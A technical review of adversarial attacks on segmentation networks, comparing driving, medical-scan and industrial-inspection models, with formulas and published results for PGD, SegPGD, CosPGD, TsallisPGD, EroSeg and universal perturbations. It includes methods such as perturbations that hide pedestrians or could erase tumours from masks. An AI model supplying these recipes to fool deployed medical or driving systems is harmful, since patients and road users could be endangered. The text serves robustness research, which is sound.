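# Do adversarial attacks on driving segmentation models carry over to medical imaging and industrial inspection?

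## The three vision tasks and the three meanings of "generalise"

An adversarial attack on a vision model is a deliberate change to an input image, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the model's output wrong. Early work focused on classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. Later work turned to semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel. Self-driving cars are a much-studied case, in which a neural network marks the pixels of a camera image as road, car or person. Similar networks outline organs and tumours in medical scans, and related ones are used to find flaws in manufactured parts.

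Papers on driving sometimes mention other fields as motivation. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues, 2025) mentions healthcare alongside driving in the first line of its abstract, but all its experiments use street images. Whether such results generalise beyond driving depends on which of three meanings is intended, and each needs its own experiment. An attack procedure may work when rerun on a CT scan, a finished perturbation may fool a network it was not made for, or a detector of attacked images may keep working on a new kind of image.

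### What each model takes in and puts out

Driving segmentation models are usually tested on Cityscapes, which Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues introduced in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016). They drove a camera through 50 cities, most of them German, over several months, avoiding heavy rain and snow. Annotators outlined everything visible in 5,000 of the images, which took more than an hour and a half per image. The labels are public for 2,975 training images and 500 validation images, and the other 1,525 images have hidden labels for benchmarking. The annotators used 30 classes, 19 of which are common enough to count in the evaluation.

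A driving segmenter takes in one such image, which is 1024 by 2048 pixels, with three colour values from 0 to 255 per pixel. For every pixel, it computes a probability for each of the 19 classes and assigns the most probable class as the label. The output is a map of about two million labels, with no pixel left unlabelled.

Medical segmenters also label points, but their input is usually a volume, a stack of slices through the body, and the labels attach to voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels. Simpson, Antonelli and colleagues (2019), in *A large annotated medical image dataset*, assembled 2,633 such images for ten tasks. One task is to segment the liver and its tumours in 201 CT scans. Another is to segment three sub-regions of a brain tumour in 750 MRI studies, each with four differently weighted scans of the same head. The output is a mask, the set of voxels that belong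 to the organ or tumour, and often most of the volume is background. CT values measure X-ray absorption rather than colour. They are in Hounsfield units, a scale on which water is 0 and air is about −1000, and Simpson and colleagues left them unscaled to keep that meaning.

Industrial inspection often works without classes. Its standard benchmark, MVTec AD, has 5,354 images of ten kinds of object and five kinds of surface texture. *MambaADv2* (2026) reports a split of 3,629 normal images for training and 1,725 images for testing. According to *SwinAD* (2026), models are trained only on normal samples, while the test set includes both good and defective parts, with the defects marked pixel by pixel. Each product has few images. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) lists 209 training images and 83 test images for the bottle category, and 63 of the test images show a defect. The toothbrush category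 has 60 training images.

Industrial anomaly detectors are trained on good parts alone because nobody can list in advance all the ways a part may go wrong. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2021) introduced PatchCore, a widely used method in which a network pretrained on everyday photographs turns small regions of images of good parts into lists of numbers, which are stored in a memory bank. A new part gets a high anomaly score where its regions resemble nothing in the bank. The detector outputs a score for the whole image and for each location, and a person has to choose the threshold above which a part counts as faulty.

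| | Driving segmenter | Medical segmenter | Industrial anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One colour image of a street | CT or MRI volume | One image of a part or surface |
| Output | One of 19 classes for every pixel | Mask of an organ or tumour | Anomaly score, per image and per pixel |
| Training material | Fully labelled scenes | Scans with masks drawn or checked by experts | Good parts only |
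| Usual score | mIoU | Dice | AUROC |
| What an attack has to do | Move pixels from one class to another | Shrink, enlarge or displace the mask | Push a score across the threshold |

These differences depend more on the task than on the industry. *MambaADv2* also runs its anomaly detector on brain MRI, liver CT and retinal photographs, so a "medical imaging" model can be an anomaly detector too. Industrial inspection remains unsolved even without attacks. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that mainstream methods clearly struggle on MVTec AD 2, a newer benchmark with transparent, mirror-like and overlapping objects.

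### The vocabulary of attacks

An *adversarial perturbation* is the pattern of numbers an attacker adds to a street image so that, say, the segmenter labels a pedestrian as road. Its *budget*, written ε, is the most any pixel value may change. With ε = 8/255, a red value of 120 on the 0–255 scale can end up anywhere between 112 and 128. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) mostly used a budget of 10 on the same scale, which they considered perceptible only on closer inspection.

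For a CT scan, the same perturbation budget (ε) can be applied only after the Hounsfield values have been rescaled to a fixed range, and its size in Hounsfield units depends on that range. A budget of 8/255 is about 12.5 units if the range spans 400 units and about 63 if it spans 2,000. Two papers can therefore use the same ε but allow quite different changes to the scan.

Most perturbations are fitted to one image, but a *universal perturbation* is a single fixed pattern that fools a model on many images. Metzen and colleagues computed one from 1,700 Cityscapes training images that contain pedestrians, then added it unchanged to validation images not used in the computation. The network stopped recognising 92% of the pixels it had previously labelled as pedestrian, while 86% of the remaining pixels matched the labels the attackers wanted to preserve.

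An *adversarial patch* is a visible, confined region of an image, often printable, whose pixels may take any value. Shekhar and colleagues placed a patch of 200 by 200 pixels in the centre of the street image, covering just under 2% of its area. The real-world equivalent would be a poster or a sticker, but they only ran digital tests.

The attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as the changes the attacker may make. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker has the target model's weights and gradients, which show how to change each pixel to increase the error. An engineer with a copy of the car's segmenter could mount this kind of attack. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker lacks this access. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes two alternatives. The attacker can query the target many times and adjust the perturbation based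 on its outputs, or compute the perturbation on a *surrogate model*, a different network to which the attacker has full access. Someone without access to the car's software might download a public Cityscapes network, attack that, and hope the same perturbation works on the car's segmenter.

Attacks also differ in aim. An *untargeted* attack succeeds if it causes any wrong output, while a *targeted* attack, which is usually harder, must cause a particular one, such as an empty road.

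### Scores that do not line up

Take a single class, "person". Let TP be the number of pixels that show a person and carry that label, FP the number that carry the label wrongly, and FN the number of person pixels the model missed. The two common overlap measures are

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Dice = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

IoU and Dice both run from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Driving papers report the mean IoU over the classes, or *mIoU*. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024) examined five networks that score between 77% and 82% mIoU on clean Cityscapes images. Medical papers more often report Dice.

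Since both formulas use the same three counts, one converts into the other for any single class:

IoU = Dice / (2 − Dice).

A Dice of 0.80 is thus an IoU of 0.80 / 1.20, or 0.67. A liver model at 0.80 Dice and a road model at 0.67 IoU overlap with the truth equally well, though the first score looks much better. A ten-point drop in Dice can also be a larger or smaller drop in IoU, depending on the starting score. If an attack lowers Dice from 0.90 to 0.80, IoU falls fifteen points, from 0.82 to 0.67, but if Dice falls from 0.30 to 0.20, IoU falls by less than seven points.

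The conversion from Dice to IoU does not hold for published averages. If a model scores Dice 1.0 on one class and 0.6 on another, the mean of 0.80 would convert to an IoU of 0.67, but the two IoU values are 1.0 and 0.43, and their mean is 0.71. The fields also pool their counts differently. Cordts and colleagues add up TP, FP and FN over the whole test set before dividing, so large objects dominate the result. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (Malik, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) computes the drop in Dice for each scan and then averages over scans, so a scan with a small tumour counts as much as one with a large tumour. Comparing damage across fields would require the raw counts, or at least the per-class scores, and papers seldom report the raw counts.

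Anomaly detectors output scores, whereas segmenters output regions, so neither overlap measure applies until someone picks a threshold. The usual measure is *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one; random scoring gives 50%. *Multi-AD* (2026) distinguishes image-level AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank defective parts above good ones, from pixel-level AUROC, which does the same for defective and sound pixels.

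AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so an attack can do harm without changing it. If a perturbation raised every part's score by the same amount, AUROC would stay the same, but a factory still using its old threshold might reject all its good parts.

Researchers also use the same measure to evaluate detectors that flag attacked images. For these detectors, the positive case is an attacked image, whereas in industrial inspection it is a defect such as a scratched bottle, so a score of 95% in one literature is not comparable to the same score in the other.

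### Method, perturbation and detector transfer

*Method transfer* means that the same attack procedure succeeds when someone reruns it against a model for another task. For example, Malik and colleagues took CosPGD, a white-box attack designed for two-dimensional segmentation, and adapted it to volumes. They ran it for 20 steps, with a budget of 8/255, on SegResNet, a network that segments 13 abdominal organs in CT. SegResNet's Dice score, 81 points out of 100 on clean scans, fell by 61 points, while random noise lowered it by half a point. Only the procedure carried over from two-dimensional images, since the attack computed a new perturbation for each scan from SegResNet's own gradients.

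*Perturbation transfer* means that a perturbation computed on one model or domain fools another without being recomputed. Metzen and colleagues computed a universal perturbation on one street-scene segmenter, FCN-8s, and added it to the input of another, PSPNet. The overlap between PSPNet's output and the true labels fell from 75.8% to 8.8%. They had designed the perturbation to make the network report a particular false scene, but PSPNet's output overlapped with that scene by only 9.5%. The perturbation was therefore very effective at disrupting PSPNet's output but failed to control it. Both networks label street scenes, so the experiment doesn't test transfer to medical scans or industrial inspection images.

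*Detector transfer* means that a detector of attacked images keeps its accuracy on attacks, models or domains it was not built on. Maag, Resner and Fischer trained a simple classifier on clean Cityscapes images and images from one weak attack, then tested it on a range of other attacks. They report an average detection accuracy of 89.36% across attacks and networks, but they set the decision threshold each time to whichever of 40 values scored best, which a working system could not do. Results were also uneven. On the network DeepLabv3+, their detectors did poorly against an untargeted iterative attack, even though that attack did heavy damage. On another network, DDRNet, detectors trained without attacked images beat those trained with them.

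An attack method can work on many models even if the perturbations it makes for one model don't transfer to others, as Shekhar and colleagues show within driving alone. They used one procedure to make a patch for each of seven segmenters. Every patch lowered the mIoU of the model it was made for, by 0.035 to 0.385, but none worked on the other models. The most harmful patch, made for BiSeNetV2, lowered that model's mIoU from 0.684 to 0.299 but shifted each of the other six by less than 0.001 compared with a patch of random noise. The medical results show a similar gap. CosPGD lowered UNet's Dice score by 43 points, but the same altered scans lowered the scores of five other networks by only about 1.3 points on average, compared with around 0.7 for random noise. Transfer between medical models is not always this poor, since a different attack on UNet, which alters the frequency content of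 the scan, lowered the scores of those five networks by about 43 points.

An attack rerun on a new model follows that model's gradients and needs only some weakness within the budget, whereas a finished perturbation works on a second model only if both models share the same weakness. Successful transfer is therefore better evidence that a rerun would work than the reverse. If a perturbation made elsewhere fools a model, then a harmful perturbation within the budget certainly exists for that model, and an attacker with full access has a good chance of finding one at least as bad.

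Neither result helps predict what a detector will do, because a detector responds to the traces an attack leaves, not the damage it causes. The classifier that Maag, Resner and Fischer trained takes as input the averages of three measures of the segmenter's uncertainty and the average probability of each class, which makes 22 numbers per image with 19 street classes. It missed the iterative attack on DeepLabv3+ because the attack left the network predicting the wrong classes with high confidence over large areas, so there was little uncertainty to detect. An organ segmenter with 13 organs would give a different number of inputs, so the classifier would need retraining before it could run. A PatchCore-style inspection model has no class probabilities, so most of the 22 numbers could not be computed.

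## How attacks on driving segmenters are computed

To train a segmenter, engineers adjust its weights to lower a *loss*, a number that measures how far the output is from the correct labels. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise the same loss. Let p_i be the probability that the network gives to the true class of pixel i. The usual loss for that pixel, the *cross-entropy*, is −log p_i, which is about 0.01 when p_i is 0.99 and about 3 when p_i is 0.05. The loss for an image of N pixels is the average

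L = (1/N) Σ (−log p_i).

For a full Cityscapes image, the average includes about two million terms. Most of the attacks described below differ in how they weight those terms.

### FGSM and PGD

The gradient of L with respect to the image has one entry, g_k, for each colour value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. If the attacker changes each value by a small amount δ_k, the loss changes by about Σ g_k δ_k. Each δ_k must lie between −ε and ε, so the sum is largest when every δ_k has the full size ε and the same sign as g_k. This is the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy devised for classifiers:

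x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇L).

It works on a segmenter as soon as L is the average over pixels.

The estimate Σ g_k δ_k is accurate only close to the original image, and one jump of size ε may go too far for it to hold. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x_(t+1) = clip[x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t))].

The clip operation brings back any colour value that has moved more than ε from the original or left the valid range. In segmentation papers, PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget. Iterative FGSM is nearly identical but starts from the clean image. Maag and colleagues used steps of one brightness level, taking ten steps for a budget of 8/255 and twenty for 16/255. On their Cityscapes networks, iterative FGSM caused more pixel errors than the single-step attack, and PGD did about as much damage as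 iterative FGSM on most of the networks.

In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) ran PGD against PSPNet with a budget of 8/255. PSPNet's mIoU on Cityscapes fell from 73.98% to 0.96% after 10 steps and to 0.27% after 100, which leaves almost no room for a better attack to do more damage to an ordinary driving segmenter at that budget. They also attacked a PSPNet hardened by *adversarial training*, which mixes attacked images into the training set. That model scored 71.28% on clean images and 28.79% after 10 steps of PGD, which would suggest moderate robustness, but its score fell to 9.29% after 40 steps and 3.95% after 100.

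### Why plain PGD wastes effort

PGD needs so many steps because of how the cross-entropy weights pixels. For each pixel, the network computes a raw score u_c, or *logit*, for every class c, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_c = exp(u_c) / Σ_j exp(u_j).

If y is the true class, then

−log p_y = −u_y + log Σ_j exp(u_j),

and the derivative with respect to u_y is p_y − 1. Its size, 1 − p_y, is the force with which the pixel pulls on the attack. A pixel that the network already gets wrong, with p = 0.05, pulls with 0.95. A pixel that it gets right with near certainty, with p = 0.99, pulls with 0.01.

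This does no harm when the target is a classifier, which has only one label to change. In a segmenter, each colour value of the input affects many output pixels, and the attacker can only raise or lower it. Suppose one such value affects 91 pixels equally strongly. Raising it would help to flip 90 pixels that the model labels correctly and confidently, while lowering it would push one already wrong pixel further into error. The 90 correct pixels have a combined weight of 0.90 in the gradient and the wrong one has a weight of 0.95, so PGD lowers the value and makes no further pixel wrong.

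The table below applies this to five pixels. For simplicity, all the probability not assigned to the true class goes to one rival class, so the network gets the first three pixels right and the last two wrong. Each entry is a pixel's share of the total pull under plain PGD or one of four later attacks.

| p of true class | Network's label | PGD | SegPGD, first step | CosPGD | TsallisPGD, first step | EroSeg, starting threshold |
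|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 0.5% | 2% | 1% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.90 | right | 5% | 20% | 13% | 39% | 0% |
| 0.60 | right | 19% | 78% | 43% | 46% | 100% |
| 0.30 | wrong | 32% | 0% | 36% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.05 | wrong | 44% | 0% | 7% | under 0.1% | 0% |

Under plain PGD, the two pixels that are already wrong contribute 76% of the gradient. Gu and colleagues found the same imbalance in real attacks, where wrong pixels accounted for most of the total loss. A rising loss is therefore a poor measure of an attack's progress against a segmenter, and they tracked the share of misclassified pixels instead.

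### Reweighting the pixels

Their attack, SegPGD, splits the loss into a part for the pixels that are still right and a part for those already wrong:

L = ((1 − λ)/N) Σ_right L_i + (λ/N) Σ_wrong L_i, with λ(t) = (t − 1)/2T,

where t is the current step and T the total number of steps. At the first step λ is 0 and only the correct pixels count. By the last step λ is close to 0.5, which weights all pixels alike, as plain PGD does. Keeping λ at 0 throughout works less well, because pixels that the attack ignores can drift back to the right label after a few steps.

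SegPGD's weights jump. A pixel whose probability slips from just above its rival's to just below goes from full weight to none at the first step, and the direction of the attack can swing from one step to the next. Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a smooth one. They multiply each pixel's loss by the cosine of the angle between the network's class probabilities and the correct label, written as a list with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. This works out as

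w = p_y / √(Σ_c p_c²).

The weight is near 1 for pixels the network confidently classifies correctly and near 0 for those it confidently misclassifies. No schedule is necessary. In the table, the pixel at 0.30 still supplies 36% of the pull, which helps keep it misclassified.

On PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 object classes and a background class, Agnihotri and colleagues attacked the segmenter DeepLabV3 for 100 steps with a budget of about 8/255. Its mIoU fell to 6.79% under PGD, 2.69% under SegPGD and almost 0% under CosPGD. PSPNet seemed more robust than DeepLabV3 after three steps of SegPGD, but less robust from five steps on. Under CosPGD, PSPNet seemed less robust from the start.

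These results are now history, and both attacks serve as baselines for newer ones. In May 2026, Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, replaced the cross-entropy with a family of losses controlled by a number q:

L_q = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q).

As q approaches 1, this loss becomes the ordinary cross-entropy. Its gradient at each pixel is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^(1−q), so the pull becomes p^(1−q)(1 − p), which is largest at p = (1 − q)/(2 − q). With q = −2, that peak is at p = 0.75. A pixel at p = 0.99 then has about eleven times the share it has under PGD, and a pixel at p = 0.05 has almost none.

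Matyasko and colleagues found no single best value of q. On a hardened Cityscapes model, q = 0 gave the lowest mIoU at perturbation limits of 0.25/255 and 1/255, but q = −1 did at 0.5/255. They therefore raise q steadily from −2 to 1 during the attack, a schedule they chose from six candidates using separate validation images. Trying several fixed values of q and keeping the best result worked better than using any one of them, which is also why researchers use attack ensembles.

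They then compared the attacks at 300 steps each, with the same rule for choosing step sizes. The table shows PSPNet's remaining mIoU on Cityscapes, in per cent, where lower means a stronger attack. MaskedPGD is an older method that leaves out pixels that are already misclassified.

| Training (clean mIoU) | Budget | PGD | SegPGD | CosPGD | MaskedPGD | TsallisPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (68.6) | 0.25/255 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
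| Ordinary (68.6) | 0.5/255 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary (68.6) | 1/255 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hardened (64.7) | 0.25/255 | 34.9 | 34.1 | 32.1 | 32.8 | 32.8 |
| Hardened (64.7) | 0.5/255 | 20.0 | 18.3 | 14.0 | 13.9 | 14.1 |
| Hardened (64.7) | 1/255 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

TsallisPGD had the best average rank over all 21 combinations of dataset, model and budget, at 1.57 for mIoU against 2.57 for CosPGD. Its advantage comes from the two non-driving datasets. On street images, CosPGD did slightly more damage to the hardened model at every budget, and MaskedPGD matched or beat TsallisPGD on the ordinary model. For driving, replacing plain cross-entropy matters much more than which of the newer weightings replaces it.

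An attacker using the smallest budgets in this comparison would also have to feed numbers straight into the network, because saving the image with 8 bits per colour rounds away a change of a quarter of a brightness level.

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, took nearly the opposite approach in January 2026. Their attack, EroSeg, starts with correct pixels about which the network is unsure, often near the edges of objects, and spreads from there to the confident ones. At step t it counts only the correct pixels whose confidence is below

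τ_t = 1 − (1 − τ_0) e^(−βt),

with τ_0 = 0.8 and β = 0.8. In the five-pixel example, only the pixel at 0.60 counts at the starting threshold. The one at 0.90 joins at the first step, when the threshold reaches 0.91, and the one at 0.99 joins at the fourth. EroSeg also gives a weight of 0.7 to pixels whose label is not 0 and 0.3 to the rest, since label 0 is the background in PASCAL VOC.

To motivate their attack, Song and colleagues show that attacking pixels with a confidence of 1 has little effect. This follows from the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient scales with 1 − p, where p is the confidence, and is therefore zero at those pixels. The result does not show that they are hard to flip with another loss. TsallisPGD starts with fairly confident pixels and EroSeg with low-confidence ones, yet both reportedly beat SegPGD and CosPGD. Neither group tested the other's attack. Their findings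 may conflict less than they seem to, because EroSeg's threshold rises so fast that after four or five steps it includes nearly all correctly classified pixels in the loss, much as MaskedPGD does.

With a budget of 8/255, EroSeg brought mIoU on PASCAL VOC below 3% by the tenth step, ahead of PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD. That comparison is hard to interpret because Song and colleagues give α as 0.001. If α is the step size, as in the other papers, ten steps can change a colour value by only about 2.5/255, well below the budget. Agnihotri and colleagues used steps ten times as large, and CosPGD brought mIoU close to zero within the first few. EroSeg's lead may therefore hold only for small steps. For Cityscapes, Song and colleagues report only how models perform after adversarial training. A PSPNet trained against three-step EroSeg kept an mIoU of 16.42% under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 14.13%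 for one trained against three-step PGD and 2.75% for one without adversarial training.

### Attacks that choose the output

All the attacks so far are untargeted. *Dense Adversary Generation* (DAG), an early attack on segmenters, assigns each pixel a particular wrong label. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, draw a random reshuffling of the classes for each image, in which no class keeps its place, so that every dog pixel might have to become "train" and every train pixel "person". For each pixel that the network still gets right, they add up

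u_(true class) − u_(assigned class)

and change the image to lower the sum. At each step they scale the change so that its largest entry is half a brightness level. They stop when no correct pixel is left, or after 200 steps.

DAG already used two ideas that appear in later attacks. It stops attacking a pixel once the network misclassifies it, which Gu and colleagues describe as SegPGD with λ fixed at 0. It also uses raw scores instead of probabilities, so the loss gradient with respect to a pixel's scores is as large at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.60. On PASCAL VOC, the attack lowered FCN-VGG's mIoU from 65.49% to 4.09%. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the values of the perturbation and added them again, the network still scored 65.47%, so the damage came from the arrangement of the changes, not their size. DAG sets no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, but the largest change in the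 example Xie and colleagues show is under 10 brightness levels.

A pixel leaves DAG's sum as soon as it has any wrong label, so the output need not match the assigned labels and usually looks broken enough that anyone watching would notice. Metzen and colleagues wanted the output to look normal, so they defined two kinds of target. The first is a fixed scene, which the network should output whatever is in front of the camera. The second is the network's own output with one class removed. To hide pedestrians, the attacker takes the predicted map and gives each pedestrian pixel the label of the nearest non-pedestrian pixel, usually road or pavement. Neither target requires hand-drawn labels for the attacked image.

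For a target map, the signs in PGD flip, because the attacker now lowers the loss. Since the perturbation is universal, the gradient is an average over m training images:

Ξ_(t+1) = clip[Ξ_t − α · sign((1/m) Σ_k ∇J(x_k + Ξ_t))],

where Ξ is the perturbation and J the loss against the target. Metzen and colleagues ran 60 such steps on images at half the original resolution.

They had already encountered the problem of competing pixels. An attack can lower the loss further by raising the confidence of pixels that already show the desired label with modest confidence, and this can make it harder to change the pixels that don't yet show it. They therefore set the loss to zero wherever the desired label has a probability above 0.75.

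Pedestrians also take up few pixels, so an unweighted loss mostly rewards leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. Metzen and colleagues multiply the pedestrian part of the loss by ω and the rest by 1 − ω. The unweighted loss hid 41% of the pedestrian pixels and preserved 96% of the others. Setting ω to 0.9 hid 70% and preserved 94%, and the 92% and 86% reported earlier came from ω = 0.9999.

The fixed-scene attack was more precise. With a single perturbation, 60.9% of pixels in unseen validation images took the target scene's label at a budget of 2/255, 80.3% at 5/255, 91.0% at 10/255 and 96.3% at 20/255. The lowest figure is less impressive than it seems, because street scenes resemble each other and about half of the pixels may match the target without any attack. When Maag and colleagues imposed the map of one Cityscapes image on others, only around half of the pixels counted as wrong,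 and they suggest that the true scene and the target often agree on where the street and buildings are.

### What each ingredient assumes

The evidence above comes from street scenes and everyday photographs, except for Malik and colleagues' tests of CosPGD on abdominal CT. The entries below for medical scans and manufactured parts are mostly inferences from how the models work.

| Assumption | What depends on it | Medical segmenter | Industrial anomaly detector |
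|---|---|---|---|
| A gradient from output to image | Every attack above | Holds | Mostly holds |
| Class probabilities for each pixel | CosPGD, TsallisPGD, EroSeg | Holds | Fails if the output is only a score |
| More than two classes | DAG's choice among wrong labels | Depends on the task | Fails |
| A fixed camera view | A believable fixed scene | Holds loosely | Often holds |
| A typical layout | Universal perturbations, in part | Holds loosely | Often holds |

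FGSM and PGD need only a loss and its gradient, which anyone with a medical segmenter's weights can compute. PatchCore's anomaly score is a distance, which also has a gradient almost everywhere, so an attacker with the network and the memory bank could raise or lower the score with the same signed steps. The decision to pass or reject a part has no useful gradient because it jumps at the threshold, but the attacker can use the score's gradient instead.

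To compute a loss, the attacker also needs something to compare the output with. The untargeted attacks above use the true labels, but nobody has drawn the correct mask for a new patient's scan before the model processes it. The attacker can instead use the model's own prediction on the clean scan, as Metzen and colleagues did for street scenes. This works well as long as the model is usually right. For an anomaly detector, the attacker only needs to know whether the part is good or defective.

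Most of the reweighting needs only class probabilities, which medical segmenters provide for each voxel. The argument about wasted effort applies whenever the attacker uses the cross-entropy, whatever the image shows. EroSeg's extra weight for foreground may suit medical scans better than street scenes, because an organ mask has a true background, whereas label 0 in the usual Cityscapes numbering is the road.

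An anomaly detector that gives each location a single score has no true-class probability to put into these formulas. Agnihotri and colleagues also use CosPGD on outputs without classes, such as estimates of motion between video frames, by applying the softmax to the several numbers that the network outputs at each location. With only one number per location, the softmax and the cosine are always 1, so CosPGD becomes plain PGD.

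These attacks can also be computed for a model with only two classes, such as one that separates a tumour from everything else. DAG then has only one wrong label to assign to each pixel, so aiming for that label is the same as making the pixel wrong. Deleting an object becomes easier to specify, because every tumour voxel has to become background. The difficulty Metzen and colleagues had with pedestrians is likely to return, since a small tumour also fills a tiny part of the image and an unweighted average would mostly reward leaving the background alone. Their weight ω can handle this without any change.

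The fixed-scene attack assumes a fixed camera view, which driving does not provide. Metzen and colleagues had surveillance in mind, where a burglar could make a static camera's segmenter keep outputting an empty shop. On a moving car, a frozen scene would soon look wrong, which is why they developed the second kind of target. The fixed-scene attack suits factory inspection better than driving in this respect, because a camera above a production line often records one product in nearly the same position all day, and "no defect anywhere" is a believable output for almost every part. Medical scans of one body region show the same anatomy, but patients differ in size and position, so a mask copied from one patient would fit the next only roughly.

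It is less clear how much universal perturbations rely on a typical layout. Metzen and colleagues added their Cityscapes perturbations to CamVid, another set of street scenes, without recomputing them. The fixed-scene version still gave 78% of pixels the target label, and the pedestrian-hiding version hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels, but both datasets show roads from a car. In a more informative test, they built the pedestrian-hiding perturbation from identical square tiles. Smaller tiles hid more pedestrians but preserved less of the background. A small tile repeats at several heights in the image, so it cannot be tuned to where pedestrians usually stand. Hiding a class therefore seems to depend little on layout, and a universal perturbation that erases tumours might not need the scans to be aligned.

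## Attacks on medical imaging models

The FGSM, PGD and CosPGD attacks work on medical scans with little adaptation and severely degrade segmentation. Malik and colleagues tested all three on six networks that segment CT and MRI volumes. Two of the networks, UNet and SegResNet, are convolutional, which means each layer combines neighbouring voxels. UNETR and SwinUNETR add transformer layers, which relate distant parts of a scan to each other. UMamba-B and UMamba-E instead add Mamba layers, which do the same with less computation.

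Malik and colleagues trained every network from scratch on each of four datasets. BTCV has 30 abdominal CT scans with 13 organs labelled, and AbdomenCT-1k has 1,112 with the liver, kidneys, spleen and pancreas labelled. ACDC has 150 MRI scans of diseased hearts. Hecktor has 524 combined CT and PET scans of patients with head and neck cancer, with the main tumour and affected lymph nodes labelled. They also ran VAFA, the frequency attack on volumes, which cuts the scan into blocks of 32 voxels a side, converts each block into frequencies and discards some of the information there.

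### Organ and tumour segmenters

The table shows Dice scores out of 100, averaged over the six networks. The pixel attacks had a budget of 8/255, and PGD and CosPGD took 20 steps.

| Dataset | Clean | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | CosPGD | VAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTCV (abdominal CT) | 77.1 | 76.4 | 55.2 | 35.6 | 35.8 | 20.9 |
| AbdomenCT-1k (abdominal CT) | 77.9 | 76.6 | 49.9 | 30.0 | 30.8 | 19.2 |
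| ACDC (heart MRI) | 84.1 | 82.9 | 55.9 | 22.6 | 23.4 | 51.2 |
| Hecktor (tumours, CT and PET) | 73.0 | 70.8 | 46.3 | 34.1 | 34.3 | 46.4 |

Random noise lowered the networks' Dice scores by about two points at most, while PGD lowered them by between 39 and 62. On the heart scans, PGD at half the budget (4/255) did nearly as much damage as at the full budget, leaving an average Dice of 25. On BTCV, the same half-budget attack left an average of 55, so a stronger attack could still reduce the organ segmenters' accuracy further.

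An ordinary driving segmenter does worse than the BTCV networks at the same nominal budget. In tests by Gu and colleagues, ten steps of PGD brought PSPNet below 1% mIoU. The BTCV networks kept a Dice of 36 after twenty steps, which would be an IoU of about 22% for a single class. The comparison is loose because the budgets aren't equivalent, but it doesn't support the idea that medical segmenters are easier to attack.

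CosPGD did slightly less damage than PGD on all four datasets, although it clearly beat PGD on everyday photographs. This is probably because Malik and colleagues had the attacks minimise Dice instead of maximising cross-entropy. Dice must be computed from probabilities rather than final labels to give a gradient. A voxel whose true class has probability p then contributes to the gradient in proportion to p(1 − p), which is small both for voxels that are already badly wrong and for those that are confidently right. In the five-pixel example from the previous section, this cuts the two wrong pixels' share of the gradient from 76% to 43%. PGD with Dice therefore already avoids much of the wasted effort that CosPGD was meant to remove.

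In the study's white-box tests, SegResNet's Dice score fell the most, by an average of 47 points over all datasets and attacks, although the abstract ranks the Mamba networks as the most vulnerable. The two Mamba networks lost 44 and 42 points. The transformers lost the least, with 34 for UNETR and 36 for SwinUNETR.

Even the transformers' lead depends on the attack and the data. On BTCV, PGD left UNETR at 48 and SwinUNETR at 54, compared with 20 to 32 for the other four networks, but VAFA brought the two transformers down to 27 and 24. On the heart scans, PGD left every network between 20 and 25. On BTCV, 20 steps of PGD also lowered the transformers' scores only three to five points more than the single step of FGSM did. This is suspicious because such a small gap can mean that the gradient is misdirecting the attack, rather than that the network resists it.

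VAFA does not limit the change to each voxel as the other attacks do, so its scores are not directly comparable with theirs. Malik and colleagues used LPIPS, a learned measure of how similar two images look, to compare the attacked scans with the originals. By this measure, VAFA's scans were generally closer to the originals than those from the pixel attacks, except on the heart data. Most of VAFA's damage came from low frequencies, which are smooth changes in brightness across many voxels.

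Dice also doesn't show where the errors fall. On BTCV, SegResNet's Dice was 20 after PGD and 22 after VAFA. But the distance between the predicted and true organ borders, ignoring the worst 5% of border points, rose from 8 to 100 under PGD and to 72 under VAFA. PGD had scattered false organ labels farther from the real organs.

In *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018) applied a driving-era attack, Dense Adversary Generation, to brain MRI. They used the original code from Xie and colleagues, as Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) note in *Volumetric Medical Image Segmentation*. Paschali and colleagues gave the attack three kinds of false mask. One turned the whole brain into background, one moved a small share of pixels to a random class, and one enlarged only a single structure. They had 27 scans and kept a fifth, about five scans, for testing.

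The table gives average Dice scores for clean scans, scans with Rician noise (the kind MRI scanners produce) and attacked scans. The noisy and attacked scans were equally similar to the originals.

| Network | Clean | Noise | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegNet | 0.842 | 0.595 | 0.470 |
| UNet | 0.862 | 0.759 | 0.453 |
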